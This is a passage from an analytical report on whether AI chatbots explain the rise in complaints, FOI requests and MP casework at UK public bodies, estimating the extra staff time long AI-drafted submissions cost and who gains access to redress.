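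A common factor probably contributes to the rise across all these fields. Chatbots could explain it, because they can help with a complaint about a solicitor as easily as one about a council, but a general increase in people's willingness to complain would explain it equally well. Rosenbaum would be surprised if AI had played no part, but he calls the evidence "circumstantial and anecdotal", and none of the twelve bodies seemed to have analysed the question formally.

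The international study of agentic flooding by Schmitz and colleagues has a larger collection of cases but can't settle the matter either. An AI model with web search first listed 2,288 government services in 12 countries that might be experiencing a surge. The researchers kept almost all of these for further work, in which AI models gathered evidence on each service and reviewed it, and the first author made the final decision. A case had to pass three tests:

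- AI could plausibly make it easier to submit something to the service.
- There was evidence that the number or nature of submissions had changed.
- An official or a reputable outside source had attributed the change to AI.

Fewer than one in twenty cases passed, 84 in all. Officials named AI in 58 of them (69%), and only outside sources named it in the other 26.

The third test makes the dataset unsuitable for measuring AI's share of the rise, because the researchers kept only cases where someone blamed AI. The data would therefore omit a service where chatbots doubled requests but no one mentioned AI, and could include one where managers blamed AI wrongly. The 69% shows who made the attribution, but not whether it was correct. Only 25 of the 84 cases include figures for volume over time, and some of those figures began to rise before ChatGPT was released. The researchers say they can't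 make causal claims.

They argue that any other explanation would need officials in many countries and services to have made the same mistake independently. This is reasonable, but the mistakes might not be independent. Officials read the same news, and a manager who has just read about AI-written complaints may attribute a busy month to them.

### Can staff recognise AI text?

Much of the evidence depends on staff noticing that a letter looks AI-drafted. The ICO's *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence* relies on FOI officers' descriptions of long, repetitive requests to suggest that AI "may explain" the increase many authorities saw in 2025.

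These signs are unreliable in both directions. People wrote long, repetitive letters to councils well before chatbots existed, and someone who asks a chatbot for 100 plain words leaves little for an officer to notice. Staff seldom find out whether they guessed correctly, so reading more letters won't necessarily make them better at guessing.

A little algebra shows how much this matters. Let s be the true share of letters that are AI-drafted, r the share of those that staff recognise, and w the share of other letters that they wrongly suspect. Then

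share of letters suspected = r × s + w × (1 − s)

The MP's caseworker Hollie Wickens estimated that about half the emails to her office involved AI. The true share could be higher or lower, because staff may miss some AI-drafted emails and wrongly suspect others. For example, if they recognise 90% of AI-drafted emails but also suspect 30% of the others, a suspected share of 50% means a true share of 33%. If they recognise 70% and wrongly suspect 15%, the true share is 64%. These error rates are invented, and no UK public body appears to have published real ones.

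Software that detects AI text also makes both kinds of error, so its results need the same correction. Rosenbaum knew of no British research of this kind, but he cited an American study that found signs of AI-generated text in 18% of complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which handles complaints about banks and lenders. Those complaints are too different from letters to a British council for the 18% figure to apply to both.

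Even a perfect count of AI-drafted letters wouldn't show how many were sent because of AI. In the parking example in the previous section, challenges rose from 40 to 80 when chatbots made them easier. All 80 might be drafted with a chatbot, but 40 of the drivers would have challenged their penalties anyway, so only half of the challenges would be due to AI.

Something like this may be happening with Welsh complaints about councillors' behaviour, where the ombudsman has noticed frequent use of AI. But the Public Services Ombudsman for Wales' *Annual Report and Accounts 2025-26* (2026) shows that properly made complaints about councillors rose by only 3% in 2025–26, to 324, while complaints to the same office about public services rose by 29%. The numbers are small, and different people may make the two kinds of complaint. Still, chatbots were equally available to both groups, so something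 other than access to them must explain the gap.

It would be much easier to measure how long letters are than whether AI wrote them. Public bodies keep the letters they receive, and a computer could count the words in all of them for each year since 2019. No UK body appears to have published such a count, even though length is what many staff complain about most. Kaffash's *AI, A&G and Amazon Prime* quotes a practice manager who said that a letter of three-quarters of a page would run to seven pages if AI wrote it, but that is an impression from one GP surgery.

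### Other reasons for the rise

The number of complaints depends on three things:

complaints = people using a service × share who have a problem × share of those who complain

Worse services increase the share of people who have a problem, while chatbots mainly increase the share of those people who complain. Lower trust, higher expectations and better publicity for ombudsmen also make people with a problem more likely to complain.

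The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman, Amerdeep Clarke, emphasises problems with services. In a July announcement, Clarke described a growing gap between what residents expect and what they get, and "a broader and deepening crisis of public confidence". The announcement doesn't mention AI. It also cites University of Manchester research that traced many of the problems behind complaints to national failures such as inadequate funding and a shortage of educational psychologists. These psychologists assess children for special educational support, so a shortage can delay a child's plan for months and anger parents whether or not they use a chatbot.

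But it is hard to explain the whole rise by worsening services. Healthwatch England's *Two-thirds of patients and carers experience NHS admin problems* (2026) found that 66% of NHS patients and carers had at least one administrative problem in the past year, up from 64% in 2024. The share who received an invitation to an appointment after it had taken place rose from 20% to 23%. These problems became only slightly more common, while the health ombudsman's investigations grew by more than a quarter in a year. Other kinds of failure may have grown faster or become more serious, but it is more likely that a larger share of people with a problem now take it to the ombudsman.

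Other things besides AI could have led people to complain more. Kaffash reports that GPs and practice managers blame "Amazon Prime" expectations of next-day service and politicians who promise patients easy access to a doctor. In a survey of 822 GPs, 80% agreed that they were getting more complaints that were really about hospitals or community care. Some patients had tried the hospital's own complaints service and received no reply. Ombudsmen have also spent years trying to make themselves better known and easier to use. The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman's briefing lists this as a separate cause of rising demand and places it before AI.

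Chatbots can't have started the rises in GP complaints and Pembrokeshire's FOI requests, though they may have prolonged them. Written complaints about GPs were fairly flat from 2016 to 2021 and then rose by 71% between 2020/21 and 2024/25. That period began well over a year before ChatGPT's release, and few patients would have used a chatbot to complain in the first months after it. Pembrokeshire's FOI requests grew by 6% in 2022, when ChatGPT was available for only the last month.

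The best argument for a large AI effect is the acceleration in 2025–26. Complaints about English councils grew twice as fast as in the year before, in every service area, while chatbots were becoming common in households. Services rarely deteriorate that suddenly in so many areas at once.

The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman received about 6,900 more complaints in 2025–26 than in 2024–25. If growth had stayed at 16%, the increase would have been about 3,300, so faster growth accounts for roughly 3,500 complaints, or half of the year's increase. AI's share could be higher or lower than that, because AI may have caused some of the earlier growth and other causes may also have become stronger. But complaints were already growing by about 15% a year when far fewer people used chatbots, which is evidence against attributing nearly all of the increase to them.

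### Who gains from blaming AI?

A council with a failing housing service has an obvious reason to prefer to blame complaints on residents' use of AI. That explanation is convenient for central government too. Rosenbaum relays a Financial Times report that ministers were considering a lower cost limit for FOI requests, which would let authorities refuse more of them. A lower limit is easier to defend if the public believes that AI is generating the requests. Professional bodies also have an interest in how the rise is explained. Kaffash's article comes from a white paper on reforming complaints that was supported by Medical Protection, which defends doctors when patients complain about them.

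Public bodies may also have a financial motive for attributing the rise to AI, although the clearest case doesn't fit this pattern. The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman asked for an extra £1.8 million for casework in 2026–27 and, according to Beyond the Vote's summary, cited pressures on the NHS and government services.

Other people gain from leaving AI out. An ombudsman's influence depends on complaints being good evidence of what is wrong with public services, and a large number of AI-written letters would weaken that evidence. In March 2026 Hilsenrath told MPs that "AI drives demand". The introduction to the *Annual report 2025 to 2026* from Hilsenrath's office, published in July, attributes record demand to people who felt let down by health and government services, and does not mention AI. Clarke's announcement the same month was meant to persuade council leaders to reform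 their services, and mentioning chatbots would not have helped, so its omission of AI is weak evidence that AI played no role.

These interests are a reason to want better data than these people's statements, but they don't make the claims false. Many of the staff who blame AI have nothing to gain except fewer messages to answer.

### What data would separate the causes?

The most relevant research is still under way. In December 2025 the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman announced that it was commissioning an outside study of what drives demand for its service. Paula Sussex, the ombudsman, told MPs in March 2026 that the suspected causes were the quality of public services, trust in them, and AI, which had "accelerated the mechanism for raising concern". She declined to say more until the results came in, and her office does not appear to have published any by early December 2026.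 Ben Worthy of Birkbeck, University of London, is studying FOI in local government, and Rosenbaum says the findings so far are consistent with some increase linked to AI.

The cheapest way to improve the evidence would be to add two optional questions to complaint forms, asking whether the person used AI and whether they would have complained without it. Some people would answer wrongly or not at all, particularly if they feared that staff would take an AI-drafted letter less seriously. The answers would still be more direct evidence than an officer's guess based on how a complaint is written.

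Public bodies could also compare written complaints with those made by telephone, where a chatbot helps less. Suppose written complaints to a council rise by 40% in a year and telephone complaints by 10%. Worse services should push up both, so written complaints would have risen by roughly 10% without AI, and the remaining 30 percentage points are a first estimate of its effect. This estimate would be too high if chatbots had led people to write when they would otherwise have phoned, so the council would need to check whether the mix of people who write and who phone had changed.

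Councils know how many bins their crews missed and how many special educational needs plans they issued late. Comparing those figures with the number of complaints would help show how much of the rise is due to worse services. If late plans rose by 5% and complaints about them rose by 40%, most of the increase would have to come from parents' greater readiness to complain. But the comparison wouldn't show whether parents were readier to complain because of chatbots or because they had lost patience.

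Chatbot companies have the most direct information. Schmitz and colleagues cite an estimate that about 1% of requests to Google's Gemini concern dealings with government. If a company published monthly counts of complaints drafted for UK users, researchers could compare them with monthly figures like those Rosenbaum collected. The counts would include drafts that people never sent and miss complaints drafted with other companies' chatbots.

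## What does a long AI-drafted submission cost the people who must answer it?

Staff need much longer to read a twenty-page complaint and check its legal claims than they do for a two-page one, but finding out what happened takes about the same time for both. The total time therefore increases less than tenfold.

### From the inbox to the reply

If a resident sends a council 20 pages about a delayed social care assessment, an officer has to read them all, because a valid grievance could be on any page. Ombudsmen have the same problem. At the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee on 24 March 2026, the MP Sam Carling asked how the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman's office handled huge dossiers challenging its decisions, and whether staff went through them in detail. Paula Sussex, the ombudsman, replied, "We still need to go through it."

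The officer then has to work out what the resident wants. When Daniel Cusani, deputy head of a Kent grammar school, received a 58-page complaint about exams, he wanted to know its main point and what the family hoped to get out of it. That "gets lost in a 60-page document", he said in Schools Week's *Huge rise in parent complaints driven by AI, headteachers warn*. Eichler reported that Wiltshire Council has the same difficulty with longer AI drafts that contain factual errors or get a council's responsibilities wrong. Organisation matters as well as length, because a 20-page complaint that opens with a clear summary can be easier to deal with than a four-page one that wanders.

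The officer then has to check whether each law cited exists, applies in that part of the UK, means what the letter claims, and is relevant to the delayed assessment. This work grows more with the number of citations than with the number of pages. An invented law can take longer to check than a real one, because the officer has to look in several places before deciding that it doesn't exist. Claire Pannell, general counsel of Anthem Schools Trust, told Tes, a magazine for teachers, that citations of non-existent legislation were the most confusing part of these complaints and took extra time to unpick. Few complaints officers are lawyers, so a doubtful citation may also take up a solicitor's time.

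If the grievance is still unclear, the officer has to ask the resident to explain it. A phone call may take only 20 minutes, but reaching the resident can use up several of the ten working days the council has for its first answer.

The length of the letter hardly affects the investigation. The officer looks up when the request for an assessment arrived, asks the social care team what happened and compares that with the council's policy. Extra pages add to this work only if they raise more facts to check. In hospitals, the slow part is often getting an answer from the doctors and nurses involved, which a shorter letter wouldn't speed up. Complaints teams quoted in the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman's *Learning from complaints* (2026) said that some clinical staff were defensive or slow to engage, partly because they had no protected time for complaints.

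The extra time a reply takes depends on how the council reads its duties. *Addressing the challenge of AI-generated complaints*, a guide by the law firm CMS, advises that organisations often don't have to engage with every point and should concentrate on the core issues. English councils have less freedom, because under their ombudsman's Code they should address all the points raised. An officer can partly satisfy both by grouping, say, 25 numbered points into three issues, but the grouping also takes time, and a resident who can't find one of their points in the reply may well write back.

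Residents may still dispute the reply. Rebecca Hilsenrath, the health ombudsman's chief executive, told the committee that caseworkers who reject a complaint can expect a 20-page challenge within half an hour. She said these challenges are often "completely misplaced" and cite irrelevant legislation. Lawrence Foley, who runs the ten-school trust Future Academies, described something similar in Tes' *Schools face ‘unsustainable’ rise in AI-generated complaints* (2025). He said a school spends hours preparing a considered response, and within 24 hours it "feels like" the parents have given it to a chatbot and asked how to take the complaint further.

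The half-hour turnaround is better evidence of AI than the style of the letter, because twenty pages contain about 10,000 words, which would take more than four hours to type at 40 words a minute without a pause. Staff still can't ignore such a challenge, because it may be valid. Hilsenrath said the office had upheld 8% of the challenges it received in the past year.

### A worked example

No UK public body appears to have published timings for these steps, so the times below are invented. They rest on the following assumptions:

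- A page holds 500 words, and an officer reads 200 words a minute.
- The short letter cites one law and the long one cites twelve. Each takes ten minutes to check.
- The short letter makes three points and the long one makes twelve. Each point after the third adds ten minutes to the reply.
- The sender of the long letter answers with a 20-page rebuttal that cites six more laws, and the officer takes 40 minutes to reply to it.

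| Step | 2-page letter (minutes) | 20-page letter (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Read it | 5 | 50 |
| Find the grievance | 5 | 30 |
| Check the law | 10 | 120 |
| Ask for clarification | 0 | 20 |
| Investigate | 240 | 240 |
| Reply | 60 | 150 |
| Deal with the rebuttal | 0 | 150 |
| **Total** | **320 (5 hours 20 minutes)** | **760 (12 hours 40 minutes)** |

The long letter takes 2.4 times as much work as the short one. Of the extra 440 minutes, only 95 go to reading, including reading the rebuttal, and 170 go to checking the law.

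Wiltshire received 783 formal complaints in 2025–26, or about 65 a month. If three officers handled them, each with 120 hours a month for casework after leave, training and meetings, they would have 360 hours between them. If every letter were two pages long, the work would take 347 hours a month, and the team would just about keep up.

If 13 of the 65 letters, one in five, are 20 pages long, they add 95 hours a month, so the team needs 442 hours but has 360. It can finish about 53 complaints a month, leaving 12 unfinished. After a year, about 145 complaints are waiting, which is nearly three months' work. A fourth officer would solve the problem, but the team can't hire one on a fixed budget.

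The example shows how a minority of long letters can make a team that was coping fall steadily behind. Wiltshire's real team may be quite different, though. Its complaints officers also dealt with 2,384 service requests that year, and other departments usually do part of the investigation.

The result depends heavily on how thoroughly the officers respond. Suppose they check only the two laws that could change the outcome, answer the core issues in an hour, and spend ten minutes replying to each rebuttal after reading it. The long letters then add 35 hours a month instead of 95, and the shortfall drops from 82 hours to 21. The risk is that officers miss a good argument deep in a long letter.

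The number of complaints adds to the workload, as well as their length. Wiltshire's formal complaints rose by 27% in 2025–26, or about 14 more a month. Even if those extra complaints were only two pages each, they would take 74 hours a month at the rate in the example. A council would therefore still have much of its problem if every letter were short.

### How common are these letters?

The Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between consumers and financial firms, found that in a small sample of its cases, up to a third of the replies to its initial assessments appeared to be generated or heavily assisted by AI (Harris, 2026, *Embracing AI's transformational impact on consumer complaints*). Some of the replies were helpful, but others took caseworkers significant time to verify. Harris, the service's chief operating officer, doesn't give the size of the sample or explain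 how staff recognised the AI text.

The most extreme submissions came from claims management companies and lawyers, some of whom sent more than 200 pages, with many errors, in response to a six-page provisional decision. At the reading speed in the example, 200 pages take more than eight hours, so an officer would spend a full working day reading before checking anything. The consumers in these cases may be paying substantial fees for text that a chatbot wrote.

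Harris also writes that long, inaccurate AI complaints to financial firms are "not yet a major operational issue for the sector", though an emerging risk. That is much less alarming than the press coverage of public bodies, and it comes from an organisation well placed to see the problem. But financial firms can raise prices to pay for extra complaints staff, which a council can't easily do.

Schools report more strain. The law firm Browne Jacobson (2026) surveyed school and trust leaders in spring 2026, and 45% had seen more complaints that appeared to be AI-generated or AI-enhanced. Among those who had experienced such complaints, 89% said they were longer and more complex, 81% said the tone was more formal or legalistic, and 71% said they contained legal references or precedents generated by AI.

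The firm says its respondents represent more than half a million pupils, but its announcement doesn't give the number of respondents. Fifty trusts with 10,000 pupils each would reach half a million, in which case the 89% could describe about two dozen people. Leaders struggling with complaints also had more reason to fill in the survey, and Browne Jacobson, which advises schools on complaints, benefits if schools think they need help. These problems don't make the answers false, and other reports agree with them, but the percentages are less exact than they look.

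Teacher Tapp, which polls teachers through an app, found that 61% of heads had noticed AI in complaints, according to Schools Week. This is compatible with the 45%, because a head can notice AI without seeing an increase. Neither figure measures the share of complaints that involve AI. John Walker of PHP Law, who advises schools, estimated that share at about a third of the complaints he dealt with, but schools presumably send their lawyers the worst ones.

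Estimates of the total number of complaints vary even more. Irwin Mitchell's *What can the government do to reduce the 'tsunami' of trivial complaints* (2025) cites research by the charity Parentkind, in which heads dealt with an average of five complaints a week. Pioneer Educational Trust told Schools Week it had received six in six months. Parentkind probably counted many complaints that a trust would not log as formal.

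The total number of complaints had not risen at Anthem, which then had 16 schools. But the proportion "clearly" written by AI had gone up, and Pannell said each complaint took longer to deal with. Foley's trust was getting more complaints overall as well as more of this kind. He said its schools were receiving five or six letters a week like a 45-page one about a permanent exclusion. At the rate in the worked example, five or six 20-page letters would add 37 to 44 hours of work a week, or about one full-time job across ten schools.

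The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman spoke to senior leaders and their teams at NHS trusts across England and published a summary in May 2026. Every trust said complaints were rising, in some cases by as much as 100%, and trusts also reported more complaints written using AI. Some of these were too long or contained errors, which made extra work for complaints teams, though the summary doesn't estimate how much.

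Browne Jacobson's *AI in the courtroom* (2026) says that a BBC report of 25 August emphasised a growing and disproportionate burden on schools and local authorities.

### MPs' offices

MPs' caseworkers have seen some of the largest increases in workload, but the link to AI is weaker than the November headlines suggested. *Casework Crisis* (Lilly, 2026) gives two examples. The office of Ben Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP, opened about 40 cases a month in 2017 and now opens 150. Hollie Wickens, the caseworker at the centre of the Guardian's story, worked in the late 2010s for an MP who received around 1,000 emails a month. Her current MP's office can receive double that, although this compares two different MPs.

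Lake said that "Covid changed everything", because casework rose in the pandemic and never fell back. Lilly also blames declining public services and confusion about which body is responsible for what. People know they have an MP, so they write to the MP about problems such as potholes. The article came out before Wickens told The Guardian about an AI "onslaught", and mentions AI only as something that might help offices cope. Most of the growth since 2017 must have causes other than chatbots, which were not available to consumers for the first five of those years.

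An MP's office is also badly placed to absorb extra work. One case can lead to several email chains, and staff may have to contact a council, a hospital trust and a government department before they can answer. Staff used to catch up during quieter summers, but those have largely gone. Charlotte Nichols, a Labour MP, estimated that she can have 400 unanswered emails at a time.

The GMB union's claim that caseloads had at least doubled in some offices is plausible given Lake's figures. GMB has over 1,500 members working for MPs, so it hears from many offices, but it doesn't appear to have published the supporting data. Its statement on the 2026–27 staffing budget, *MPs’ staff pay deal 'a step in the right direction'*, is about pay. The Independent Parliamentary Standards Authority (IPSA), which funds MPs' offices, planned a 3.5% rise for all staff and proposed another 2% for certain roles,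 including caseworkers. Higher pay may persuade experienced caseworkers to stay, but it doesn't increase the number of staff available to answer emails.

Nobody collects casework figures centrally, because each MP is a separate employer. IPSA asked office managers for data in October 2025, according to Parallel Parliament's *Members* (2026). More than a year later, a working group was still gathering evidence. Meanwhile, according to an answer published in UK Parliament's *Members* (2026), IPSA is running two pilots to test whether better training and AI features in casework software help offices manage their caseloads. It is also drafting a proposal for trained temporary caseworkers and has commissioned outside research with visits and interviews. If that research records how long different cases take, its timings could replace the invented ones in the worked example.

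### Arguments that start sooner and last longer

Many complaints end with a conversation. A parent is angry about a lost coat, the teacher apologises and finds it, and nobody writes anything down. A formal letter makes it harder to settle a complaint this way because it obliges the school to start a formal process.

School leaders think parents are now making formal complaints without talking to the school first. In Browne Jacobson's survey, 90% of leaders said parents escalated complaints faster than two years earlier, and 63% said parents were less willing to talk once they had used AI to draft a complaint. Mark Greatrex, chief executive of Bellevue Education Trust, told Schools Week that parents chose the formal process "because it looks professional".

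AI may make parents harder to talk to, since a chatbot's list of legal breaches could persuade a mildly annoyed parent that the school has done something serious. But parents who have already given up on the school are also the most likely to ask for a strong letter, and they would have been hard to talk to anyway. The survey can't separate these two explanations because it recorded leaders' impressions of parents and didn't compare similar disputes with and without AI.

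Figures from complaints about solicitors give an idea of how much longer a complaint takes when it can't be settled informally. The Legal Ombudsman tested a procedure in which law firms first try to settle informally, and Legal Futures' *New approach to client complaints may be needed in age of AI* reports the results. Of 631 complaints, 57% ended at this early stage, in seven days on average. A full investigation can bring the total to eight weeks. The Law Society, which represents solicitors, warned that AI-assisted complaints may be harder to settle early and that complainants challenge the outcome even when the firm has handled the complaint properly, though it described its evidence as anecdotal. Only ten providers took part in the test, so the 57% may not hold elsewhere, but even a modest fall in early settlements would lead to many more full investigations.

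A chatbot also makes it easy to send the same grievance to several organisations. Foley said that more parents were going straight to the schools inspectorate Ofsted or the Teaching Regulation Agency, which can ban teachers. The trust then has to answer the parent as well as letters from the Department for Education and other bodies asking for assurances. Three or four sets of officials are then working on what the parent may see as one complaint.

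### The effect on staff

The hours spent are only part of the burden. Cassandra Williams, head of a Norwich primary school, received a four-page complaint the morning after a teacher covered a child's verruca with gym tape. It accused the school of breaching human rights and set out what the family would do about it. Williams spent hours on the letter before concluding that it had no real substance. A specialist lawyer might have seen that in ten minutes, but a head who isn't a lawyer can't safely assume that a threat is empty.

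Walker had seen "masses" of threats of legal action against individual members of staff, but had not seen one case in which the action would have been relevant. Complaints also arrive by email in the evening, when a head has nobody to ask. A union representative in Norfolk told Schools Week that people weren't sleeping.

In Browne Jacobson's survey, 23% of leaders said a sharp rise in parental complaints had contributed to staff leaving in the past year, and another 48% said staff had considered leaving. These answers cover all parental complaints, whether or not parents used AI to write them. The survey also recorded employers' views of why staff left, and people who resign usually have several reasons.

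PoliticsHome reported a survey of 627 MPs' staff in which 50.9% were experiencing psychological distress and 64% had difficulty meeting the demands of the job in the time expected. Staff described a "tsunami" of casework, but also growing abuse and threats. Long AI-drafted emails add to the workload of people who were already struggling, but the survey can't show by how much.

When an experienced caseworker leaves the health ombudsman, the replacement needs ten months of training before handling cases alone. The same delay applies to extra staff, so caseworkers hired with new money in April could not work alone until the following February.

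### Longer waits for everyone else

When a team has no spare time, spending hours on a long letter delays other people's cases, so someone who wrote half a page by hand may wait longer.

In her evidence in March 2026, Hilsenrath said she expected about 3,400 cases to be waiting for a caseworker at the end of that month. If demand kept growing at the same rate, the queue would reach about 5,500 a year later, and the office would need to investigate 16,000 cases a year, about twice as many as three years earlier.

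Those forecasts imply that the queue would grow by 2,100 in a year, so the office would finish about 13,900 of the 16,000 cases, a shortfall of 13%. At that pace, the queue would grow from about three months' work (3,400 cases) to nearly five (5,500). The office considers a queue of about one month's work acceptable and was aiming to return to that by March 2027 through greater efficiency, changes to its selection of cases and more money.

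The forecast covers all complaints, so AI's share of this is unknown. The long rebuttals add work after a decision, when the case no longer counts as waiting, but answering them takes time that caseworkers could have spent on the next case. Harris mentions another by-product, mistaken complaints about the Financial Ombudsman Service itself, which can slow its responses to other users.

Comparing ombudsmen is a poor way to measure AI's effect. Charlotte Cane, a committee member, pointed out that the health ombudsman took 67 days on average to assess a complaint, compared with 35 at the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman. Both receive AI-drafted complaints, so AI is unlikely to explain much of the gap. Sussex said about 85% of her office's work concerned health, where it almost always needs clinical advice.

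An ombudsman can shorten its queue by taking fewer cases, but some people who would have waited for an investigation then get none. The health ombudsman scores each case out of ten, based on factors such as how badly the person suffered and whether the problem affects others. Cases needed a score of three when the scheme began in April 2025, and have needed a four since November 2025. Hilsenrath's example of a three was someone in moderate pain whose surgery was delayed. Her example of a four was a man whose mother was discharged with a kidney tumour, was not properly monitored and died of cancer.

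In February the office considered turning away the fours as well, but instead asked the Treasury for money for more caseworkers. Hilsenrath said it would have to reconsider if the Treasury refused. She agreed that the office might investigate a case now and decline an identical one six months later because it was busier. This may be the most serious effect of rising demand, and it harms people who don't know that others sent 20-page submissions.

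More demand doesn't always produce a longer queue. The Public Services Ombudsman for Wales closed 29% more complaints in 2025–26 than in the year before, matching the growth in public service complaints it received. Hilsenrath's office had raised its productivity by about 20% in three years and hoped for another 10% from digital tools. Public bodies evidently have some room to work faster, but if demand grows by a quarter every year, they would have to speed up by as much every year to keep pace.

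### Drafts that save time

Some AI-drafted submissions reduce the work. Ombudsman Western Australia's *AI in complaints* (2026), a guide for government agencies, says AI can help people write clearer complaints, which makes it easier for an agency to understand the problem and help. Harris agrees that clear, accurate and well-structured submissions help caseworkers find the main issue more quickly. NHS trusts made a similar point to the health ombudsman, while also describing the extra work.

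Someone who is upset, or who finds writing difficult, may send six pages in which the important date appears once, near the end. A chatbot can turn them into a single page that gives the dates in order and states what the person wants. In the worked example, six pages take 15 minutes to read and one page takes two or three. If the officer also avoids a 20-minute phone call to clarify the complaint, they save about half an hour in total.

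Clear drafts save little time compared with what long ones add, though, because even a perfect letter doesn't shorten the investigation. In the example, a long letter with a rebuttal adds 440 minutes and a clear draft saves 30, so it takes about 15 clear drafts to offset one long letter. The team would save time overall if fewer than one in 16 AI-drafted letters were long.

Nobody knows what proportion of AI-drafted complaints are long. Staff remember the 58-page complaint about exams, but they answer a tidy one-page letter quickly and may not notice that it was AI-drafted. Interviews and surveys of staff will therefore tend to overstate the average time that AI-drafted letters take to answer. A council could get a better estimate by recording the length of each complaint and the hours spent answering it for three months.

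## Who gains access to redress, and do AI-drafted complaints succeed?

Most people who are unhappy with a public service never complain. YouGov surveyed 7,540 UK adults for the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman in October and November 2022, just before ChatGPT came out. *Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman (PHSO): Complaints Research* (Gosschalk, Prescott-Smith and colleagues, 2023) reports that, among people who had been unhappy with a service, only 34% of white people and 40% of people from ethnic minorities had complained.

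Because most unhappy people don't complain, a small change in their behaviour has a large effect on the number of complaints. Out of 1,000 unhappy people, roughly 350 complain and 650 don't. If one in ten of the 650 started to complain, complaints would rise by 65, or 19%. Not all of the 650 have an unmet need, though. In the survey, 24% of those who hadn't complained thought the problem wasn't serious enough.

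### Why people kept quiet

The most common reason for not complaining, given by 45%, was that it changes nothing. People could give several reasons, and 28% feared that a complaint would harm their future service. The same share thought nobody would take them seriously. A chatbot does little to address any of these concerns. It can write a better letter to a GP surgery, but a patient who fears worse service still has to go back there.

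A chatbot helps much more with not knowing how to complain or not having time, and these problems were most common among the young. Of the 18- to 29-year-olds who hadn't complained, 27% didn't know how to, and 32% said they had no time or that it would take too long, compared with 13% of people aged 70 or over. Young people were also the least likely to complain when unhappy with a service. 73% of them didn't, compared with 56% of people in their sixties.

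People on low incomes had different reasons for not complaining. In households with less than £20,000 a year, 38% of those who didn't complain feared that doing so would affect the service they got afterwards, twice the share in households with £60,000 or more. The lower-income group was also more likely to say that they couldn't get the support or advice they needed (17% against 9%) or that mental health difficulties had stopped them (20% against 4%). A chatbot can supply some of the missing advice, but the fear is harder to remove, because someone who depends on a service and can't afford an alternative has more to lose by annoying the people who run it.

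Disabled people and those with long-term health conditions complained more often than others when unhappy (42% against 29%). They use health services more, and their problems may be more serious, so the higher rate doesn't show that they face fewer obstacles to complaining.

### The decline of legal aid and free advice

Complaints procedures are meant to work without a lawyer, but many people still need someone to tell them what they are entitled to. In England and Wales that help has become harder to find. Legal aid is government-funded legal help for people who can't afford a lawyer. The Legal Aid, Sentencing and Punishment of Offenders Act 2012 significantly reduced its scope in civil cases, according to a parliamentary research note summarised in WiredGov's *Access to Justice* (2026). From April 2013, legal aid no longer paid for most advice on welfare benefits, debt and employment, or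 for much of the advice on housing. Special educational needs and judicial review stayed in scope, for people poor enough to qualify. The cuts affected help with ordinary letters as well as court cases, because legal aid had partly funded specialist advisers at law centres and charities.

Even people who qualify for legal aid may not find a provider. The Public Law Project's *No system at all* cites a national survey in which only 1 in 16 attempts by support organisations to refer someone to a legal aid provider succeeded. The survey counted attempts, not people, so some people may have found help after several tries. Legal Futures reports that MPs on the Public Accounts Committee found "significant gaps" in face-to-face provision, particularly for housing and debt advice. Neither the Ministry of Justice nor the Legal Aid Agency could show that it understood any better whether people without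 internet access were getting help. The committee's chair, Sir Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, warned that the reforms might be remembered as an "extinction event" for access to legal advice in large parts of the country (Public Accounts Committee, 2026).

Other people earn too much for legal aid but can't afford a solicitor. The Legal Aid Practitioners Group (LAPG) says the Justice Committee's report *Access to Justice* (July 2026) found overwhelming evidence that this "justice gap" is growing.

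According to the Legal Services Board's *AI tools show real promise to increase access to legal services*, about 32% of adults in England and Wales who have a legal problem get no professional support, often because of the cost or because they don't know where to turn. The Board, which oversees the regulators of lawyers, thinks AI could give these people a more affordable route to help. Their realistic alternative to a chatbot is usually a search engine or a relative, so the chatbot should be compared with those rather than with a good solicitor.

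### Who uses chatbots for legal problems?

The best UK figures come from the JUSTICE survey. Of the 1,428 people who reported a legal dispute in the previous two years, 233 (16.3%) had used a chatbot for help with it. The share was 26% among 18- to 24-year-olds and 10% among 55- to 64-year-olds. Chatbot users were also more likely than non-users to be male and to have a job.

Most chatbot users had other places to get help. They drew on an average of 3.7 sources of help, such as friends, search engines and government websites, compared with 1.9 for everyone else. JUSTICE found that only 6% of chatbot users, about 14 people, relied on the chatbot alone. They made up 1% of everyone with a dispute.

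JUSTICE concludes that the justice gap may be widening for women, older people and the unemployed. In JUSTICE's *One in six people with a legal problem turning to AI* (2026), its deputy legal director, Ellen Lefley, says AI is meeting some unmet need "but not helping the most excluded or marginalised". The survey supports her claim about unmet need better than her claim about exclusion. Its participants came from Prolific, an online panel that pays people to take part in studies, so it could not reach people who are offline. Offline people presumably use chatbots even less, which would make the true share of users lower than 16.3%. The published results also don't break down chatbot use by income, first language or disability, so they can't show whether poorer or disabled people with internet access are missing out.

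Chatbots may reach some people who lack legal help. In one result, 33.9% of chatbot users had sought a solicitor's advice, compared with 44.6% of other people with a dispute. The chatbot users may have been unable to afford a lawyer, or they may have had smaller problems that didn't need one. Differences by age also suggest that chatbots reach people who lack help. Young people use chatbots most, and in the 2022 survey they were the least likely to complain and the most likely to blame lack of time or knowledge. Campaigners don't usually mean young people when they talk about exclusion, but young people did stand to gain from help with complaints.

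The Legal Services Board's consumer research, *AI in Legal Services* (Keating and Gosling, 2026), examined people's expectations of AI rather than their use of it. It combined a representative survey of 1,000 adults in England and Wales with workshops and interviews with experts. Younger and more digitally confident people were more optimistic about AI, and so were people from ethnic minorities. This last result is encouraging because, in the YouGov survey, people from ethnic minorities were less likely than white people to feel they had a right to complain (84% against 94%). However, no UK survey appears to have tracked whether this optimism leads to actual complaints.

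Many of the experts Keating and Gosling interviewed expected a two-tier system, in which people with little money rely on free automated advice while others pay for a service with professional oversight and insurance. The tools may divide in the same way. Schmitz and colleagues point out that several companies offer free text generation, but the most capable AI agents are paid services. If people start paying agents to chase replies and meet deadlines, the gain from AI will depend more on income than it does now.

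#### A different pattern in the United States

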